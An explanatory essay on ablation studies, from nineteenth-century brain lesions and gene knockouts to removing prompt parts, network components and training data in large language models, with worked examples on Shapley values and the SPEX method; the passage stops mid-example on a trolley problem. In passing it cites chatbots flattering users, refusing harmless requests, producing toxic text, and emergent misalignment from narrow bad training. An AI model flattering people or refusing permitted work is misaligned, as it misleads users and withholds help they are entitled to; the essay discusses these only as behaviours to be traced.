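# Ablation studies for tracing a model's behaviour to its inputs, and why they are rare for large language models

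## What an ablation study is and where the method came from

An ablation study is an experiment in which a researcher removes or disables one part of a system, measures how the system behaves without it, and credits the part with the difference. People use the method on things too complicated to understand by looking at them: brains, genomes, speech recognisers and, more recently, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The inference comes down to one subtraction. Let m(S) be some measurement of the whole system S, and m(S − p) the same measurement after the part p has gone. Then

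contribution of p = m(S) − m(S − p)

Suppose a program transcribes 90 out of 100 sentences correctly, but only 70 after its grammar rules are removed. The grammar rules are then credited with the difference of 20 sentences.

That number is hard to dispute as a description of what the removal did. Using it to describe what the part does in the intact system requires assuming that the removal disturbed nothing else and that the remaining parts carried on as before. Neither assumption is safe, as physiologists were learning from animal experiments long before anyone tried the method on a computer program.

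### Lesions in brains

In the early 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens began cutting away parts of the brains of living animals. *Medical and Physical Intelligence*, a news column of the period, describes how he removed a pigeon's cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain, slice by slice. After the first slice the pigeon was a little weak and hesitant. By the middle layers it staggered as if drunk, and soon it could walk only by propping itself on its wings. In the end it could not hold any position and either tumbled about or lay flat. It saw and heard perfectly well throughout and kept its head up.

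Because the bird lost its balance but kept its sight and hearing, Flourens had grounds for tying the cerebellum to the control of movement in particular. If it had lost everything at once, the experiment would have shown only that damaging the brain harms a bird. He found a similar contrast on a smaller scale in a second pigeon. When he removed the right lobe of its cerebrum, it immediately went blind in the left eye, but the iris of that eye still contracted.

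Flourens began these experiments with an older question about which nervous tissues respond to irritation. According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, he did not plan them as an attack on Gall, the anatomist who assigned each mental faculty its own organ in the brain, although later writers often present them that way. The naturalist Georges Cuvier reported Flourens's findings to the French Academy of Sciences in 1822. Flourens's *Experimental Researches on the Properties and Functions of the Nervous System* first appeared in English in 1831, and the translator recommended it as a relief from "abstract discussion, and vague analogies".

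However, Flourens concluded from his ablations that psychological processes have no separate places in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* traces the dispute over this view through the following century. One of its main figures was the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who washed away large portions of animals' brains with a powerful jet of water. According to an 1882 report, *Recent Results of Experiments upon the Brains of Animals*, destroying much of one side of the brain temporarily paralysed half the body, while destroying much of both sides permanently dulled the senses without abolishing them.

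The measured effect of removing tissue can depend on when the animal is examined. If Goltz had examined his animals only in the first days, the missing tissue would have looked necessary for movement, but later it did not. The same tissue was missing both times, yet m(S − p) had changed because the damaged animal recovers. In 1881 Goltz debated David Ferrier, a Scottish neurologist who, unlike Goltz, believed that functions have places in the cortex. Ferrier seemed to have won, although the 1882 report treats the difference between the two men's results as difficult to explain.

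The American psychologist Karl Lashley reopened the question in the 1920s. He taught rats the way out of a maze, removed part of the cortex, and put them back in to test their memory. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology*, a history of his dispute with the Dutch physiologist F. J. J. Buytendijk, describes one such experiment on 19 rats with between 14 and 50 percent of the cortex injured. Lashley found that memory loss depended on how much cortex was missing, not on which part, which suggested that memory of the maze was not stored in one place. He called this mass action, and he used equipotentiality to mean the capacity of any intact region to take over from a destroyed one. *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* retells a thought experiment in which a surgeon slices off the whole cortex, turns it through 180 degrees and lets the severed fibres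 join up at random. Lashley expected this to disturb behaviour very little.

Few neuroscientists would now agree with him on this. His postdoctoral researcher, Roger Sperry, held that particular cells and connections have particular jobs. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* presents the lesion results as support for a more moderate view, that memory depends on circuits that span several regions and work together, and is not stored at any single point.

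The psychologist Walter Hunter also proposed a more deflationary reading in 1930, arguing against Lashley. A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. If each region of cortex serves one of these senses, a small lesion anywhere impairs one of them, and a larger lesion impairs more. The amount of cortex removed would then predict how much the rat's performance declined, even though each region had its own function. Lashley's finding that the location of the lesion made no difference may therefore have been partly due to his use of mazes, because a task that draws on several senses is poorly suited to locating the region that serves any one of them.

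### Double dissociation

Flourens's tumbling pigeon is what neuropsychologists call a single dissociation, in which damage to one structure harms one ability and spares another. This pattern doesn't prove that the structure is specialized for the harmed ability, because that ability may simply be more fragile. If balancing is harder than seeing, any large enough brain injury might upset balance first, even one outside the cerebellum.

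In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named the remedy double dissociation. The researcher looks for a second injury, elsewhere in the brain, that has the opposite effect. The textbook case comes from two patients known by their initials. Surgeons treating H.M. for epilepsy had removed the inner parts of both his temporal lobes. He could repeat a string of digits as well as most people but retained almost nothing new for longer than a few minutes. K.F., who had damage to the left side of his brain, could reliably repeat only a digit or two, yet he learned lists of words normally over repeated trials. If holding digits in mind were just the easier task, K.F. should have done better at it than at learning lists. Together, the two cases are strong evidence that short-term and long-term memory rely on at least partly different mechanisms.

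This inference is still not a proof. In 1995 the cognitive scientist David Plaut tested it on a small artificial neural network whose construction he knew, because he had trained it himself to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. Damage at one place impaired its reading of abstract words more, and severe damage at another impaired its reading of concrete words more. Yet neither place was a store for abstract or concrete words. Both took part in reading all the words, but did different kinds of work. A double dissociation shows that two lesions have different effects, but working out what the damaged parts are for also requires some theory of how the system works.

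### Gene knockouts

A lesion removes part of a developed brain, but in a knockout experiment geneticists disable a gene before the organism develops. They let the organism grow up without the gene and compare it with normal relatives. Mario Capecchi, Martin Evans and Oliver Smithies worked out how to do this in mice during the 1980s and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

Deleting a gene often had surprisingly little effect. When a large collaboration deleted nearly all of the roughly 6,000 genes of baker's yeast, one at a time, fewer than a fifth were essential for growth in a rich medium. Some of the others matter only under conditions the laboratory did not reproduce, such as heat or starvation. Some have a near-duplicate elsewhere in the genome. Sometimes the organism compensates for the loss by making other genes more active.

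If removing a component changes almost nothing, the component may be irrelevant, or other parts may have compensated for its loss. A 2015 zebrafish study from Didier Stainier's laboratory distinguished between these explanations by comparing two ways of removing a gene's function. When the researchers temporarily blocked the products of a gene called *egfl7*, the embryos developed severe blood vessel defects. When they disabled the gene itself, most embryos were fine. The blocking agent did much less harm to fish that already lacked the gene, so general toxicity could not explain the defects. The activity of a family of related genes had also increased in the mutants, but not in the fish with the temporary block.

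The two experiments on *egfl7* measured different things. Blocking the gene's products showed what an embryo loses when a part it was relying on stops working, while the knockout showed what a fish is like if it never had the part. These results can differ greatly, and the experimenter can't tell from the subtraction alone which one it has produced. Methods of ablating a language model differ in the same way.

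### Newell and the speech machines

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into the field. He used it in a tutorial on speech-understanding systems at a 1974 IEEE symposium, and the tutorial was published in January 1975 in *Speech Recognition*, the volume of symposium papers edited by Reddy. Newell took the term from biology because he wanted it for an engineering problem. Engineers knew what each component of these systems was designed to do, but not how much it contributed to the performance of the whole.

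The systems Newell had in mind were unusually well suited to ablation. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University, where Newell worked, demonstrated a program called Hearsay-I in June 1972. *The Hearsay Speech Understanding System* (Reddy, Erman and colleagues, 1973) includes an example of how it recognised an utterance. Hearsay-I consisted of separate "knowledge sources", one for the sounds of speech, one for grammar and one for meaning, which communicated only by writing guesses on a shared data structure, the blackboard. In its chess task, the source for meaning used the position of the pieces to rule out senseless interpretations. Reddy later noted in a survey of the group's work, *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, that researchers could remove a knowledge source from the successor program, Hearsay-II, to test how effective it was.

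Reddy also explained why designers had to test parts inside a complete system. A designer faced 10 to 15 decisions, each with 3 to 10 workable options, which gave roughly a million to a hundred million possible designs. The choices interacted, so the merit of each depended on the others. An ablation therefore measures a part's contribution to the system tested, and that contribution may not be the same in another system.

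Newell said the method requires graceful degradation, meaning that the system keeps working, but less well, when a component is missing. If a program has ten components and fails completely when any one is removed, subtraction credits each component with all of the program's performance. The experimenter learns only that every component is necessary. Many early AI programs were this brittle, so researchers usually replaced a sophisticated component with a simple one instead of deleting it. For example, they would substitute an exhaustive search for a selective one and measure the difference in performance.

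Where removal did work, the average effect was often the least interesting result. A program predictably slows down without its cache, the store in which it keeps answers for reuse, but a table of ablations by problem type can show whether it slows down equally on every type. By 1986 the builders of a program that designed pulley systems and heat sinks had run 125 experiments on different configurations of it, because they saw no other way to find out how its components affected one another.

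The Carnegie Mellon group's best program was Harpy, which was harder to take apart than Hearsay-II. This looks like an early sign of later difficulties. Harpy did away with separate knowledge sources and compiled its knowledge of grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation into a single network. On a vocabulary of 1,011 words and with the same simple grammar, Harpy misunderstood 5 percent of sentences and Hearsay-II about 16 percent, and Harpy was between 2 and 20 times faster. Language models have gone much further than Harpy in the same direction, because nobody wrote their components to do particular jobs.

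### From experiment to standard table

As machine learning turned to neural networks, ablation studies took on a standard form. A paper proposes a method with several new components, and a table lists the full method's score and its score without each component. A small example comes from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Its developers reported that removing any one of its middle layers reduced accuracy by about two percentage points, and they used this to argue that the network's depth was important.

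An ablation table helps readers check whether a new method's better score comes from the idea in the paper's title or from something else. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained in 2018 that authors often bundled many changes together without showing which one had helped, and that sometimes the gain came only from careful tuning of the settings. Reviewers now routinely ask for missing ablations. *AblationBench*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether language models can do the same. In 350 cases, the model must find the ablations that a finished paper lacks, and in another 83 it must propose suitable ones from a description of the method.

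In these tables, "without" often means that the researchers retrained the network from scratch with the ingredient left out. Training AlexNet took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards, so a laboratory could do a few extra training runs to add rows to the table.

### What there is to remove in a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far, and it writes by choosing one, adding it to the sequence and computing again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has many billions of them, organised in layers that process the text one after another. Most layers contain attention heads, small units that bring information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing.

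Training sets a model's parameters in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text from web pages, books and computer code. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected, higher-quality material. Finally, post-training on conversations, people's preferences and tasks with checkable answers turns the text predictor into an assistant. Every training run also involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. A number called the training seed fixes these choices, and the same recipe with a different seed produces a somewhat different model.

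In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of ablation as versions of one procedure, in which a researcher removes part of the prompt, the network or the training data and observes the effect on the output. They add that every ablation requires additional runs of the model or additional training runs.

The kinds of ablation differ enormously in the time and computation they take. To ablate a prompt, a researcher deletes a sentence from it and runs the model again, which may take seconds. To ablate a component, such as an attention head, a researcher blocks its output while the model is producing an answer. This leaves the trained parameters unchanged, so it is a lesion in Flourens's sense. As with Goltz's animals, what remains can sometimes make up for the loss.

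Documents cannot be deleted from a trained model, because each one slightly changed many parameters that other documents also changed. The researcher has to take the documents out of the collection and train another model without them. Data ablation therefore resembles a gene knockout, in that the new model develops without the documents and may learn the same behaviour from the remaining data. If it does, the experiment has shown that the documents were not necessary for the behaviour, but they could still have contributed to it in the original model.

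Butler and colleagues' demonstrations reflect how much computation each kind of ablation takes. They ablated prompts for GPT-4o mini, a commercial chatbot model from OpenAI, and attention heads in a language model answering questions on American history. They ablated training data for a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as horses and trucks.

Ablation is common in work on language models. Researchers routinely remove parts of prompts and disable parts of networks. Retraining is also common when the models are small and the aim is a better product. Before an expensive training run, a developer will often train a series of small models on different mixtures of data to see which mixture scores highest. But researchers rarely retrain a model with billions of parameters, leaving out a chosen part of its data, to explain something the original model does, such as flattering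 its users or refusing a harmless request. Cost is the most obvious obstacle, though not the only one.

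## Deciding what to remove and what to compare

A developer whose chatbot flatters its users might suspect a batch of forum posts in the training data. To find out what the posts contributed, she could compare the chatbot with a model trained without them, with slightly less weight on them, or with other text in their place. These comparisons can lead to different answers, so she has to choose one before paying for any training.

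### Three comparisons for training data

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, write the three comparisons as formulas. Let θ be the trained model's parameters and f(θ) the measured behaviour, such as the percentage of test conversations in which the chatbot flatters the user. The suspected item, z, can be one document or many.

- Removal: f(θ without z) − f(θ), averaged over the random choices of training
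- Reweighting: ∂f(θ_ε)/∂ε at ε = 0, where z has weight 1 + ε in training instead of its usual weight of 1
- Mixture replacement: f(θ_w′) − f(θ_w), where w is the old mixture of data and w′ is the new one

The effect of removal is the rate without the input minus the rate with it, which reverses the sign of the usual ablation subtraction. If flattery falls from 30 percent of conversations to 20 percent without the posts, the effect is −10 percentage points.

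Researchers average over many runs because a single run with the posts and a single run without them would differ partly by luck, depending on the training seed. But as Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC*, an average describes what a newly trained model would tend to do, not what one particular finished model would have done with different data. To study a particular model, they fix the seed, so that any change in behaviour must come from the data. A developer deciding whether to license the forum posts for her next model wants the average, but if she is explaining an embarrassing incident with a chatbot she has already released, she wants the fixed-seed comparison.

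An average can also miss an effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained many small networks to fit a curve through a set of points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from one training run to the next. The researchers therefore propose comparing the whole spread of outcomes with and without an item. In the chatbot's case, removing the posts might leave average flattery unchanged while making some runs flatter constantly and others hardly at all.

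Removing an item reduces its weight from 1 to 0, whereas reweighting measures how steeply the behaviour changes as the weight moves slightly away from 1. Reweighting gets so much attention because influence functions can estimate this slope without retraining. If the behaviour changed linearly with the weight, the slope would give the effect of removal. But suppose a model could learn a phone number from a web page even at half the page's normal weight. A small change around full weight would make no difference, so the slope would be zero, although removing the page would leave the model unable to recite the number.

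For simple models the two do agree. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) found that the slope closely matched the results of retraining for logistic regression, a basic classifier, on images of handwritten digits. Bae, Ng and colleagues found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the match was poor for neural networks, mostly because the slope and retraining measure different things. The slope describes how a finished model would adjust from its current parameters. Retraining starts again from random parameters and may arrive at a different solution. It may also move the parameters because the original run stopped early and there was more to learn from the rest of the data. For most networks they tested, errors in calculating the slope were at least ten times smaller than these differences.

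Mixture replacement is closest to what developers do in practice. A training run usually has a fixed budget of tokens, so leaving out the forum posts makes room for other data. Flattery may fall if novels replace the posts, but it could rise if transcripts of customer service calls do. Matlin and colleagues therefore treat the replacement data and the budget as part of any claim that the posts cause flattery.

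Many experiments called ablations are of this kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each candidate source for midtraining by training small models on data drawn half from the new source and half from the mixture used in the previous large run. This is a sensible way to decide whether to adopt a source and to catch bad combinations early. But it measures the combined effect of adding the new source and halving the old mixture's share, and it gives the new source a share that it would probably never have in a full run.

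The ablations in *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an openly licensed training dataset, look more like removal, though they may also have replaced the missing data with more of the rest. The researchers trained one model on the full dataset, one without its web text and one without its instruction and reasoning data, all at a scale of 100 billion tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.41 without the web text and to 0.03 without the instruction and reasoning data. The second drop leaves little doubt that the instruction data mattered. But if the runs were equally long, the model trained without that data was also trained on more web text than the full model, and the drop of 0.44 would reflect both changes.

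### Necessary, sufficient and useful

Removal tests whether an item was necessary, meaning that the behaviour would not have occurred without it. To test whether the item is sufficient, a researcher has to add it to a model that lacks the behaviour. The two tests measure different things, and an item can easily pass one and fail the other.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether language models can report on changes to their own internal activity. The researchers added a pattern representing a concept, such as bread, to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They scored the model by subtracting its rate of false alarms from its rate of correct detections. OLMo's developers publish models from intermediate stages of training. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo model scored −11.5 percentage points before it was trained on pairs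 of preferred and rejected answers, and +14.4 afterwards.

The preference pairs covered several domains, and the researchers looked for the one responsible. Leaving out any single domain still gave a score between +8.3 and +14.2, and training on any single domain alone gave between +3.8 and +14.9. So no domain was necessary, and each was sufficient to some extent. From the removals alone, the researchers would have concluded that no domain mattered much, and from the single-domain models alone, they could have credited whichever domain they tried. The contrast between preferred and rejected answers, which all the domains shared, did matter. When the researchers trained the model on the preferred answers alone, the score was −13.5.

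Items can also be necessary without being sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a small circuit in a language model in which an attention head helps carry the words "Nobel" and "Peace" to a particular neuron. Disrupting the words, the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so all three are necessary. But when the input is corrupted, restoring the neuron's output brings the behaviour back, while restoring only the words or only the head does not. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, the effect of disrupting such a component and the effect of restoring it place no limit on each other's size.

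Neither test shows whether more of the same data would be useful in future. Pages that taught a model to spell French words may have been indispensable early in training and add nothing now that it can spell. The model may also have learned nothing from a treatise on French verse at first, but find it useful once it knows the language. To account for this, Matlin and colleagues define conditional data value, Δ_f(a | θ_t, w, B_t), as the change in the measurement f from making a change a to the data, given the model's present parameters θ_t, the mixture w and the remaining training budget B_t. All three conditions shift during training, so the documents that mattered most in the past are a poor guide to what to buy next.

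### A worked example with two items

Two documents, A and B, are enough to show the difficulty with single removals. Let f be 1 if the trained model answers a test question correctly and 0 if it does not. The value is f(AB) for a model trained with both documents, f(A) or f(B) for a model trained with only that document, and f(∅) for a model trained with neither. The rest of the training data stays the same, and the model cannot answer correctly without at least one of the two documents.

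In the first case, both documents state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and the question is where she was born, so either document is enough. In the second case, A gives her birthplace, B states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and the question is which country's capital she was born in, so the model needs both documents. In the third case, included for comparison, the documents cover unrelated facts, there is one question on each, and f is the fraction answered correctly.

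| | Either is enough | Both are needed | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(∅) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f(A) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| f(B) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| f(AB) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect of A, f(AB) − f(B) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Leave-one-out effect of B, f(AB) − f(A) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Sum of the two effects | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each document | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The leave-one-out effect of an item is how much of the behaviour is lost when it alone is removed. When either document is enough, both effects are 0, so neither document appears to have done anything, even though together they account for the whole behaviour. When both are needed, each effect is 1, so the effects add up to twice the actual behaviour. The separate effects sum to the right total only in the third case.

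Shapley values repair the sum. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. The partners join one at a time, each receives whatever the total gains on their arrival, and the shares are then averaged over every possible order of joining. With two documents there are two orders, which gives

Shapley value of A = ½[f(A) − f(∅)] + ½[f(AB) − f(B)]

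When either document is enough, the one added first gets 1 and the second gets 0. When both are needed, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. In both cases, each document's average over the two orders is one half.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the idea to training data, partly so that people could be paid fairly for supplying it. They showed that, apart from an arbitrary scaling factor, it is the only scheme that meets three conditions. An item that never changes the result has a value of zero. Two items that always make the same difference have the same value. If the overall score is a sum of separate scores, an item's value is the sum of its values for those scores.

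These conditions have drawbacks. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects to treating equal items equally, because a seller who copies someone else's dataset then earns as much as its creator while adding no information. The table shows a more serious problem for tracing a behaviour. A Shapley value of one half is the correct share of the credit in all three cases, but it doesn't show whether removing a document would end the behaviour, halve it or leave it unchanged.

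The last row does. The interaction between A and B is

f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(∅)

and it measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of what each document does by itself. It is −1 when the documents duplicate each other, +1 when they depend on each other and 0 when they work separately. Zero needs some care outside so simple an example. Two real documents may overlap in some respects and complement each other in others, and *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) shows that the term gives only the difference between the two tendencies, so they can cancel.

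The case in the first column of the table is probably the common one in a large body of text. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyse a dataset made up of groups of interchangeable examples, where a model needs only one from each group. If every group has at least two members, every leave-one-out effect is exactly 0. The Shapley value of an example is the value of its group divided by the number of members, so if a thousand documents state the same fact, each gets a thousandth of the credit. A tiny value may therefore mean that a document hardly mattered, or that it was one of many that together mattered a great deal.

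Researchers often estimate the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the estimates for each example. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, added a correction for the interaction between each pair of examples. They compared both estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, and the corrected estimate ranked the groups' effects considerably better. All six combinations used small models, and none used a language model.

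A few researchers have directly measured interactions between portions of a language model's training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this for emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in a narrow area makes a model misbehave more widely. The researchers kept the amount of bad data constant, spread it over up to four domains, and measured how far the training shifted the model. For comparison, they trained a separate model on each domain alone, with as much data as that domain had in the mixture, and added up the shifts. The interaction came to about a tenth of the total. This was below the threshold they had set before the run, but about as large as the whole difference between the bad mixture and an equally varied mixture of harmless data.

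### How many items, and of what size

Two documents required four models. In general, n items have 2^n subsets, because each item can be included or left out, and a complete account of the items' effects needs a result for each subset. Ten items have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have more than a million.

Nobody trains a million language models, so experimenters test only some combinations. Measuring the leave-one-out effects of twenty items takes 21 models, one trained on everything and one without each item. Removing every pair as well takes another 190 models, and would reveal when two documents duplicate each other, but not when three do. If three documents all state Curie's birthplace, removing any one or two of them leaves the model able to answer, and every interaction calculated from those runs is 0. Ghorbani and Zou approximated Shapley values by adding items in randomly drawn orders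 rather than every possible order, stopping each time once further items made little difference. Butler and colleagues use an algorithm called SPEX to search for the few large interactions.

The other way to keep the number down is to choose larger items. A corpus of a hundred million documents may divide into a few dozen topics or a handful of sources, and a researcher can leave out each source in turn. But this also changes what the result means. Removing one article that gives Curie's birthplace tests whether that article was indispensable, which it almost certainly was not. Removing every sentence that mentions the birthplace tests whether the model needed to read the fact at all. Removing the whole encyclopaedia that contains the article also removes much else, including much of the model's practice in answering questions about people, and a wrong answer afterwards might be due to any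 of these losses.

A large unit can also combine data that helps a model with data that harms it. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the value of the medical records from each of 22 British health centres to a model that predicted colon cancer. The records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor of the disease in the overall population, but in Nottingham's records, patients with and without the disease did not differ noticeably in age. The researchers suspected that this was why the records harmed the model. If they had grouped the centres by region, a positive total might have hidden Nottingham's negative value.

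Removing a small unit of text, such as a single passage, may have little effect if duplicates remain in the data, and the result can depend on what counts as a duplicate. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could finish word for word from the first half. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained again. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models could still finish about 40 percent of the passages. When they also deleted text that shared shorter strings of words with a passage, the figure fell to about 1 percent. Some of the passages the new models could still finish had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without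 having read the passage.

Sometimes a document is too large a unit. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents each fact came from, then tested whether existing attribution methods could find those documents. The evidence for a fact was in just a few tokens of a document, and methods that averaged over the whole text diluted it. Repetition also made the right documents harder to find. One widely used method found about 90 percent of them when each fact had a single document, but under 10 percent when each had 50.

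Zachary Coalson and colleagues had the same difficulty with a real behaviour in an experiment published in 2025. As Matlin and colleagues recount it, Coalson's team wanted to reduce the toxic language of a small model trained on a billion tokens of web text. They scored each document by its estimated influence on toxic output. Dropping the highest-scoring 10 percent reduced toxicity by 10 percent at most. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by a third, but also made the model 21 percent worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

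The document scores reflected three things: ordinary function words, odd high-scoring tokens in harmless text, and passages that really were toxic. When the researchers penalised small clusters of high-scoring tokens during training, about 2 percent of the total, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level without making the model noticeably less fluent. So the failure of the first attempt did not rule out the data as a cause, because the toxic material was in pieces smaller than a document.

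### What each kind of claim needs

Statements about where a behaviour comes from often mix several claims. "The model flatters people because of the forum posts" may mean that the posts contributed, that their flattering tone is the reason, or that a model trained without them would flatter less. Matlin and colleagues separate five questions and list the evidence each one requires and what that evidence does not establish.

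| Question | Evidence required | Not established by it |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | An estimate of contribution for a stated behaviour and a stated comparison | That the same data will be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Inspection of the data's content, wording and structure, with rival explanations considered | That a pattern which makes sense to a reader is the one the model depended on |
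| Does the relationship predict new outcomes? | Predictions checked against evidence that played no part in making them | That predicting attribution scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
| Does a proposed change to the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and also measures its side effects | That the explanation behind the change was right, or that the change will work elsewhere |
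| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account that links data, internal representations and behaviour | That the account identifies the best data for future training |

They call this a ladder, which is slightly misleading because the questions don't have to be answered in order. A developer can show that a change to the data helps without understanding how it works. The scheme is also a proposal from a position paper that reports no new experiments. Still, it is useful for finding the weak point in a claim. Coalson's team, for instance, had good evidence on the fourth question, because suppressing the tokens reduced toxicity, and some evidence on the fifth. But they tested larger models on the same slice of web text in which they had found the tokens, so they left open whether the pattern would help to clean up a different body of text. They also left open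 whether a classifier of toxic words that needs little compute would have done as well.

Retraining without the forum posts would answer the fourth question for the developer of the flattering chatbot, and also the first if she specified what replaced the posts. It would not answer the second, because if flattery fell, the cause could be the posts' compliments, their conversational format, or their authors' tendency to agree with one another. To tell these apart, she would need to train more models, perhaps one on the posts with the compliments cut out and another with the compliments kept but the conversational format removed.

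## Removing parts of a prompt or of a trained network

Researchers can remove part of a prompt or a trained network without retraining the model, but something always takes the removed part's place. Deleting a word joins the words on either side of it, which can produce a sentence that nobody would write. When a researcher disables an attention head, later layers still receive a value in place of its output, even if that value is zero. Training may not have included anything like these inputs, so the model's behaviour can change because of the unfamiliar input as well as the missing part.

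### Deleting, masking and replacing text

A researcher ablates a prompt by dividing it into parts, removing some of them, running the model on what remains and comparing the result with the original output. The parts might be words in a short review, sentences in an article, or whole documents if the model looks up sources before it answers.

Comparing finished answers is too crude for most purposes, because a deletion can make an answer much less likely without changing it. If the answer is one of a few fixed options, researchers usually measure its logit, the score that the model computes for an option before converting the scores into probabilities. If the answer is free text, they calculate the probability of each token of the original answer given the altered prompt.

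Deleting a word from a prompt shifts the position of everything after it and often makes the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing the word with a mask, a marker for missing text, keeps the other words in place, but many chat models were trained on little text containing masks. Replacing it with another word can keep the sentence fluent, but the new word adds its own meaning.

Removing one part at a time can also mislead, as an example from Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, makes clear. A model judges whether a film review is favourable, and the review contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the verdict from positive to negative. Suppose, to simplify, that the score is +1 for a favourable verdict and −1 for an unfavourable one, and that the model gives these scores:

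| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | +1 |
| only "never" | −1 |
| only "fails" | −1 |
| neither | +1 |

Removing either "never" or "fails" lowers the score by 2, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that both words make the review favourable. But removing both changes nothing, because each word's effect depends on whether the other is present.

### Searching for interactions with fewer runs

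A review of 100 words has more than 10³⁰ masked versions, and no one can run them all. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, gets by with a tiny fraction of them. It starts by rewriting the table of scores as a sum:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over every group of parts T

Here S is the set of parts that the researcher keeps, f(S) is the score, |S∩T| is the number of parts in both S and T, and F(T) is the weight of the group T. This is a form of the Fourier transform, and it converts the 2^n scores into 2^n weights without losing information. For the film review, the pair "never" and "fails" has a weight of 1 and every other group has a weight of 0. The score is therefore (−1)² = 1 if the researcher keeps both words, (−1)⁰ = 1 if she keeps neither, and (−1)¹ = −1 if she keeps just one.

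The rewriting helps because it replaces four numbers with one. Kang and colleagues argue that real prompts behave similarly, with few large weights (sparsity), most of which belong to small groups, usually of fewer than five parts (low degree). SPEX chooses its masks so that each measurement combines the weights of many groups. Since large weights are rare, many of these sums contain only one large weight. SPEX then shifts the masks in known ways, which flips the sign of that weight or leaves it unchanged, depending on which parts belong to the group. The pattern of flips identifies the group. SPEX borrows this decoding step from error-correcting codes, which add extra digits to a message so that the receiver can locate errors.

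For 100 words and groups of up to five, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model, even though there are some 75 million groups of exactly five. The researchers used the recovered weights to predict the model's scores on new random masks. The predictions were up to 20 percent better than those of methods that score each part separately. In one test, a question came with 128 sentences of background, and human annotators had marked the three needed to answer it. SPEX ranked those three together as the most important group of three.

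Twenty thousand runs for one answer is still a lot if the model is large. *ProxySPEX* (2025) cuts the number by a factor of about ten by using a third regularity, hierarchy. When a group of parts has a large weight, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. To measure this, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues listed the largest weights, removed one part from each listed group, and counted how often the remaining group was also on the list. It was there more than 80 percent of the time on samples from a review-classification task and an image-captioning task.

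ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked prompts and fits a proxy model to the scores. The proxy is a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. A decision tree is a small flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain word is present. A tree checks for one word and then another, so it builds large groups of words out of small ones. ProxySPEX can then calculate the weights from the trees without running the language model again.

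Hierarchy is only a tendency, and the simplified film review is an exception. There, the pair of words has all the weight and neither word has any alone, so a tree that picks one word at a time could miss the pair. The method probably works better on real reviews, since "fails" sounds negative by itself. SPEX has a comparable weakness, since the sums no longer separate if an answer depends on a great many groups at once.

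The most persuasive demonstration of SPEX concerns a mistake GPT-4o mini made on an altered trolley problem. In the classic version, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people and a bystander can divert it by pulling a lever. Kang and colleagues changed the story so that the trolley is heading away from the people, and the only effect of pulling the lever might be to strain a muscle. They asked the model whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever. The right answer is "true", but the model gave it only 8 percent of the time.

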